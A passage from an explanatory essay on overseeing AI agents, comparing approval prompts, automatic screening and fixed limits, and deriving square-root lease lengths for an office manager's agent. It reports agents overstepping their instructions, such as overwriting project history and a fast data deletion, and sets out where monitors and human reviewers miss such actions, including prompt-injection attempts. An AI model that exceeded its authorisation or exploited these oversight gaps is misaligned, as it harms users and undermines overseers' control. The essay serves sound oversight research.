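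### Better prompts, automatic screening or fixed limits

One response is to ask people less often and show them more each time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a human in the loop is only meaningful if that person can see for themselves what is happening in it. The experiment with four screens and the reports of prompts that concealed what a command would do both support this view. Someone approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, needs to know which files it will change.

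The main difficulty is that even the best screen let through almost a quarter of unsafe requests, under conditions that favoured the reviewer. Yan's experiment does not support the idea that removing harmless prompts is enough to make people catch the harmful ones. Automatic screening cut the prompts from 18 to 10 without removing any of the overreaching actions, yet people approved a slightly larger share of those actions than the group that saw all 18. That difference could easily be chance, and 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

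A second response is to have software judge most actions and ask a person only rarely. Anthropic has made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. Reading files and editing them within the project need no further check. For riskier actions, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, which keeps the agent's arguments and any instructions planted in that material out of the decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass decides whether to block it. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

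This check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Automatic screening is therefore weak at determining what the user has agreed to, which the user is best placed to judge. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

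Its other evidence for the check is less persuasive than the trial with testers. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the check. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so the models themselves account for most of this resistance.

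A person who handles only the rare cases may also be poorly prepared for them, because she hasn't followed the work and the requests she gets are the hardest for the software to judge. In Yan's experiment, the screening model sent every overreaching action to a person, and people approved nearly half of them. Unless the software blocks these actions itself, screening protects the principal only when the person rejects them.

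The remaining option is to set limits that don't depend on someone judging each action as it happens. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Undoing a command can't reverse the exposure of a secret, so YoloFS can also block access to sensitive files or ask the user first.

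Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software as a gate that blocked actions without asking anyone. The software tracks which files the agent used to make each new file, and checks the result of each proposed action against the user's restriction. The gate also blocks an action if the evidence is incomplete. They ran two small language models through 120 malicious tasks each. The gate reduced the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. But the monitor needs a full record of what the agent did, and when some of that record was missing, completion of legitimate tasks fell to about 77%.

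Fixed limits also have a weakness, because somebody has to choose them in advance. The gate could block the invoice rows only because the user had said that the auditor should get totals alone. Most of Yan's participants avoided committing to a rule by choosing "ask", and the "never" rules they did write blocked 11 required actions as well as overreaching ones. A file system that holds changes for later also leaves the user with a long list at the end, which she may review no more carefully than a prompt.

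The office manager should rely mainly on limits. Her agent can stay within a spending cap or a list of suppliers without her judgement, and people catch too few bad actions for her to rely on approving every order. Automatic screening can deal with commands that her limits don't cover. Her approval is most valuable for closing the old supplier accounts, because she may know that the company still needs one of them.

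### No study has varied how often people are asked and counted what they catch

Choosing an expiry period requires knowing how the catch rate changes when requests come more or less often.

The most relevant experiment is by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*. Forty-eight participants supervised simulated agents that were filling shopping carts, editing images or playing a cooking game. In some trials, participants checked the work only at the end. In others, they also checked it at points along the way. A model chose these points to minimise total time, balancing the time spent checking against the time lost if an early mistake spoiled later steps.

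Checking along the way reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to look at. This favours short intervals, since one week's changes may be easier to review than six weeks' changes.

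But this experiment measured time and preference, not how many harmful requests people refused. Participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and six of their seven trials contained one. A principal who renews a lease every week might go months without seeing anything wrong.

Anthropic's trial did measure how often testers caught bad actions, and the fall from about 17% to 5% mentioned earlier is the closest available evidence on fatigue. But the trial covered only single sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report assigning testers at random to see more or fewer prompts. Those who had already seen 50 may have caught fewer because they were doing different work or had clicked faster from the start.

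In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no errors on the first 25 requests. The reviewer's reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent 64% of all actions for review, 42% of dangerous actions got through; when it sent every action, 57% did. Reviewing more actions made the simulated system less safe, but only because Turan assumed that people tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real reviewers.

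Researchers could run such a study by randomly assigning people who use long-running agents to renew permissions daily, weekly or monthly. Some permissions would become unnecessary during the trial, for example because a supplier had lost its contract. The researchers would count how many people renewed these anyway, and how many permissions people refused although the agent still needed them. If each person faced one unnecessary permission, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a group in which 50% caught it from one in which 30% did. The trial would be slow because each person in the monthly group would answer only a few requests in a season.

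## Calculating expiry periods for a six-week task

Until somebody runs such a trial, the office manager has to use her judgement to choose the best expiry period for her agent. A calculation with assumed numbers can still help her see which permissions a shorter expiry period would protect and which need a spending cap or an approval.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What ends the authority | Typical length | Who renews it | What happens at the limit |
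|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up login | The age of the last login | Five minutes in the hosting example | The user logs in again | The service refuses the call |
| Approval of one call | One use, or a short time | Five minutes in WorkOS's tutorial | Nobody, since the next call needs its own approval | The service refuses the call |
| Autonomous mandate in Verifiable Intent | A date, an amount or a number of uses | 24 hours to 30 days | The shopper signs a new mandate | The purchase fails its checks |
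| EU exemption for small payments | Earlier payments above €100 in total or five in number | No time limit | The customer authenticates | The bank asks her to authenticate, unless another exemption applies |
| EU exemption for viewing an account | Time | 180 days | The customer authenticates | The bank asks her to authenticate |
| Elastic lease, from Parkinson and colleagues | Time, or an empty budget | 60 minutes to read, 20 to write | Software, or the owner if the budget is too small | The agent falls back to its baseline |
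| Action count, from Parakhin | A number of actions | 50 actions | Software | The agent must ask the issuer again |
| Loss budget, from *The Irreversibility Budget* | Total expected loss | One trading day | The budget refills, or a person approves extra | The program refuses the action or refers it to a person |
| Mission | An end date, or a decision to revoke | The whole task, with tokens that last minutes | The user approves a successor | The server issues no more tokens |
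| Step-long lease, from Yu and colleagues | The end of a step | One step | A program that knows the task in advance | The permission disappears |

None of these schemes sets its length by weighing the harm that a longer lease allows against the cost of interrupting someone.

### Weighing harm against interruptions

The following model is an illustration made up for the office example, not an established method for agents, and every input is an assumption. It uses three numbers:

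- λ (lambda) is the rate per hour at which the authority goes bad, for instance because planted text misleads the agent or a supplier loses its contract.
- *h* is the harm per hour from that moment until the next real check.
- *c* is the cost of one check.

At each check, the manager corrects any problem and the work continues. The cost of a lease of *L* hours follows in four steps.

1. The chance that the authority goes bad during the lease is about λ*L*.
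2. On average this happens halfway through, so the harm lasts *L*/2 hours. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same average for machine faults that only an inspection can reveal.
3. The expected harm is λ*L* × *hL*/2 per lease, or λ*hL*/2 per hour.
4. One check per lease costs *c*/*L* per hour.

hourly cost = λ*hL*/2 + *c*/*L*

A longer lease raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at λ*h*/2 = *c*/*L*², which gives:

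*L* = √(2*c* / (λ*h*))

At this length, the expected harm during one lease equals the cost of one check.

Suppose a check costs $5, or five minutes of the manager's time at $60 an hour. Suppose also that a problem with the authority arises once every 1,000 hours on average. This rate is deliberately pessimistic, since it means about one problem during the six-week (1,008-hour) fit-out.

| Permission | Assumed harm per hour | Best lease | Leases in six weeks | Harm and checks over six weeks |
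|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the order list | $1 | 100 hours | About 10 | $101 |
| Paying, with a daily cap | $100 | 10 hours | About 100 | $1,008 |
| Paying, with no cap | $10,000 | 1 hour | About 1,000 | $10,080 |

The manager can work from rough estimates. If she overestimates the harm by a factor of four, her lease will be half the ideal length, which raises the total cost by only 25%. A lease twice the ideal length raises it by the same amount. If she doesn't know how often authority goes bad, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule for unknown failure rates that keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible.

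The formula is accurate only while λ*L* is small. For a 100-hour lease, it overstates the expected harm by about 3%. For a single six-week lease, it gives 508 hours of misuse, when the correct average is 373. Misuse of catalogue-reading access does almost no harm. At one cent an hour, six weeks without any check would cost an expected $3.73, less than a single check.

### Where the square root comes from

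*A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) uses the same square root to calculate how often a long computing job should save its progress. Young's installation needed 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) reports that researchers and practitioners have relied on the result for fifty years. A computer failure destroys the work done since the last save, while a bad permission does harm until the next check, but both losses cover half an interval on average.

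Factory inspection is a closer parallel. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, consider a fault that keeps costing money until an inspection finds it. If the failure rate is constant and inspections are instant and never miss a fault, their approximate method gives exactly the formula above. They also tested several approximate schedules on a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Each schedule's expected cost was within half a percent of the optimum, which is another reason not to worry about precision.

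Elastic least privilege sets the maximum lease at *L* / *w*(*x*), which shortens leases much faster as risk rises. A permission with 100 times the power gets a hundredth of the time. If the office manager applied that rule to harm, starting from a lease of 100 hours at $1 an hour, she would get one hour at $100 an hour and 36 seconds at $10,000 an hour.

The inverse rule keeps the largest possible harm in any lease at $100. Under the square-root rule, that maximum rises to $1,000 for capped payments and $10,000 for uncapped ones. But the inverse rule doesn't account for the cost of checks. A one-hour lease on capped payments would cost $5.05 an hour, almost all of it in checks, compared with $1 an hour for a ten-hour lease.

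The square-root rule therefore suits leases that a person renews, because it minimises the expected total of harm and interruptions. The inverse rule suits leases that software renews with almost no overhead, if the aim is to give every lease the same maximum exposure. The total exposure across leases then needs a separate budget, as in elastic least privilege.

### Replacing the hourly lease with a cap

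The one-hour lease for uncapped payments is unworkable. Over six weeks it would require 1,008 checks, which at five minutes each would take the manager 84 hours, or about two full working weeks. If she sleeps eight hours a night, 336 of the checks would fall due while she was asleep, and the agent would lose a third of its time waiting for her.

She could instead allow one eight-hour lease each night. The expected harm would be $320 a night, compared with $80 for eight one-hour leases, including the cost of their checks. Over 42 nights, the difference is about $10,000.

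Software designers have also found that very short leases can be worse than none. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, nobody else can change the file without its approval. Longer leases require fewer renewal messages but make other users wait more often. Without leases, a computer has to check with the server every time it reads a file. In the measured system, a ten-second lease cut these messages to 10% of the number needed without leases, so a longer lease could remove few more.

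Gray and Cheriton's model involves a different trade-off and doesn't produce a square root. But they point out that a lease may expire before the computer can use it, because messages take time to arrive. Other users then have to wait, while the computer gains nothing. The manager would have the same problem if a one-hour lease started when it was requested and she took 40 minutes to answer. Approving each payment separately would be better, as would capping the payments so that a longer lease is safe.

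Suppose she caps payments at $1,000 a working day and allows them only between 9:00 and 19:00. The harm can then average at most $100 an hour over those ten hours. At that rate, the best lease is ten hours. She can renew the permission each morning and let it lapse in the evening, since invoices can wait overnight. This takes 30 checks over six weeks instead of 1,008.

A misled agent could still spend the whole $1,000 in the first minute, but the next morning's check can prevent a second loss if the cap refills only after she renews. If she catches 60% of problems at each check, a problem that starts during working hours would cost at most about $1,667 on average. With weekly renewals and a cap that refilled every day, the figure would be about $6,333. Both figures assume the agent spends the full cap every day and the task has enough time and money left.

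### When the manager misses the problem

If each check has a chance *q* of catching the problem, the average time until she stops it rises from *L*/2 to *L*(1/*q* − 1/2), as in the earlier calculation for stale authority. The best lease becomes:

*L* = √(*c* / (λ*h*(1/*q* − 1/2)))

Kaio and Osaki use an equivalent factor for inspections that can miss a fault. They assume, as this formula does, that each inspection has the same independent chance of missing the fault.

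Yan's participants blocked roughly 60% of overreaching actions when they judged each one. At that rate (*q* = 0.6), the calculated lease shortens from ten hours to about 6.5, and the hourly cost of harm and checks rises from $1 to $1.53. Keeping the ten-hour lease would raise that cost to $1.67, so checking more often saves only 14 cents an hour.

If the extra checks make her less careful and her catch rate falls from 60% to below about 53%, the 6.5-hour lease costs more than the ten-hour one. Recalculating the lease for her lower catch rate could make this worse, because the formula would give an even shorter lease. At the catch rate of about 14% that Anthropic measured, the best lease would be 2.7 hours, or some 370 checks in six weeks, which would probably make her still less careful.

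She would do better to improve the check itself. Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and catches 90% of problems. The best lease would be almost 13 hours, at a total cost of $1.56 an hour. That cost is about the same as with the quicker, less reliable check, but she would be interrupted half as often.

### When checks should be closer together

The model spaces checks evenly because it assumes the authority is equally likely to go bad at any time. If the risk rises with age, the checks should become more frequent. In Kaio and Osaki's example of an ageing machine, the best schedule puts the first inspection after 123 units of time and the second 77 units later. A forgotten permission may follow this pattern, since the reason for it is more likely to be gone after five weeks than after one.

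Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach the opposite conclusion for reviews that correct an agent's understanding of what a person wants. In their model, reviews take more effort as the work accumulates, and the agent drifts further from the person's intentions the longer it works without a review. They prove that, for a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between them should never shrink, so reviews should be most frequent at the start. This result applies to an agent that has misunderstood the furniture budget, but the model doesn't cover theft or stale permissions.

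Both patterns could occur during the fit-out, so the manager can reasonably start with even spacing and adjust it to what she finds. *Cadence* (2026) tested an automatic monitor that inspected coding agents at fixed intervals. In runs that were going badly, the success rate fell from 23.9% with inspections every three steps to 14.2% with inspections every 15. In runs that were going well, it stayed above 88% at every interval. These results suggest shortening the office agent's leases after the first unexpected order or edit.

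Lengthening expiry periods safely takes more evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. But even if problems with the authority arose three times in six weeks on average, there would still be a 5% chance of six weeks with none. One fit-out without problems is therefore weak evidence for a much longer expiry period next time.

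### Losses that happen all at once

A harm rate per hour suits a series of bad orders but not a deletion, which does all its damage at once. If each deletion causes a loss of *H*, the expected loss is about λ*H* an hour however often the manager renews the permission, so renewing more often mostly adds work.

A check helps only if it comes after the authority goes bad and before the deletion finishes. Suppose that interval is nine seconds, the reported length of the PocketOS deletion. The chance that a check falls within it is 0.025% with a ten-hour lease and 1.5% with a ten-minute lease. For a $50,000 loss, the shorter lease would reduce expected harm by about 74 cents an hour but add $29.50 an hour in checks.

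Holding the permission for less time in total is much more effective. If the agent can close supplier accounts for only one hour in the sixth week, the chance that the authority goes bad during that hour is 0.1%, compared with about 63% over the full six weeks. Text planted in the second week could still be in the agent's notes when the permission becomes active, so the manager should also approve the specific accounts.

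### Testing whether one approval is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that a particular action is bad, *q* the chance that the manager refuses it if it is, and *H* the loss if it goes ahead. Approval is worth its cost when:

*pqH* > *c*

If an account closure has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a mistake, a check catches 60% of mistakes, and a missed mistake loses $50,000, then each check saves an expected 0.001 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $30 and costs $5. With the same probabilities, checking an ordinary $1,000 order would save only 60 cents, so approving every such order would waste her time. But if 2% of orders from new suppliers were bad, checking a $1,000 order from one of them would save an expected $12.

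The result depends heavily on her attention. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic found late in testers' sessions, approving the account closures would save only $2.50, half its cost. The approval saves more than it costs only if the catch rate exceeds 10%.

Wrongly refusing legitimate closures also costs money. If she refused 14% of them, about the rate with the most informative screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and each refusal caused a $100 delay, the check would effectively cost about $19, still less than the $30 saving.

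She can reduce *H* before asking anyone for approval. If the company exports the old order histories and confirms that it can read them, a mistaken closure might cost $2,000 instead of $50,000. The expected saving from approval would then fall to $1.20. Making the closure easier to undo also limits the damage from the 40% of mistakes she would miss.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar test for an agent's actions in general. Under its model, if errors don't spread, it is best to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the review cost, and none when it doesn't. If an unreviewed error makes later errors more likely, some review is worthwhile even when each action does little harm. In one example, the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the best choice is to review about a fifth of actions. Edits to the shared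 order list fit this case because later edits and orders may rely on a wrong line, so the manager could check a sample of edits each week.

### Settings for the office agent

| Action | Assumed harm | Expiry period | Who checks, and when | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading catalogues | $0.01 an hour | Six weeks, or the end of the fit-out if sooner | Nobody during the task | Suppliers' public catalogues only |
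| Editing the order list | $1 an hour | One week | The manager reviews a sample of changes each week | The software keeps earlier versions |
| Paying invoices | At most $100 an hour under the cap | Ten hours, from 9:00 to 19:00 on working days | The manager reviews recent payments each morning | Named suppliers, $1,000 a day, $12,000 in total |
| Closing old accounts | $50,000 at once | One use, within five minutes of approval | The manager approves the exact list of accounts | Sixth week only, after a tested export |

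The calculated lease for editing was 100 hours, but a weekly review is easier to remember and costs only about $14 more over the six weeks. A payment needs separate approval if it would exceed the daily cap or is the first to a new supplier. Requiring approval for a $2,000 order is worth the cost if more than about one in 240 such orders is bad.

The manager should still approve the account closures after the records have been exported, because the export may be incomplete and she has to approve them only once.

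These settings require about 35 checks, or roughly three hours of her time, not counting approvals for unusual payments. A colleague could occasionally add a harmless test invoice to the morning list to see whether she notices it. A handful of tests would give only a rough estimate of her catch rate, but the estimate would be based on her own reviews rather than an experiment with strangers.
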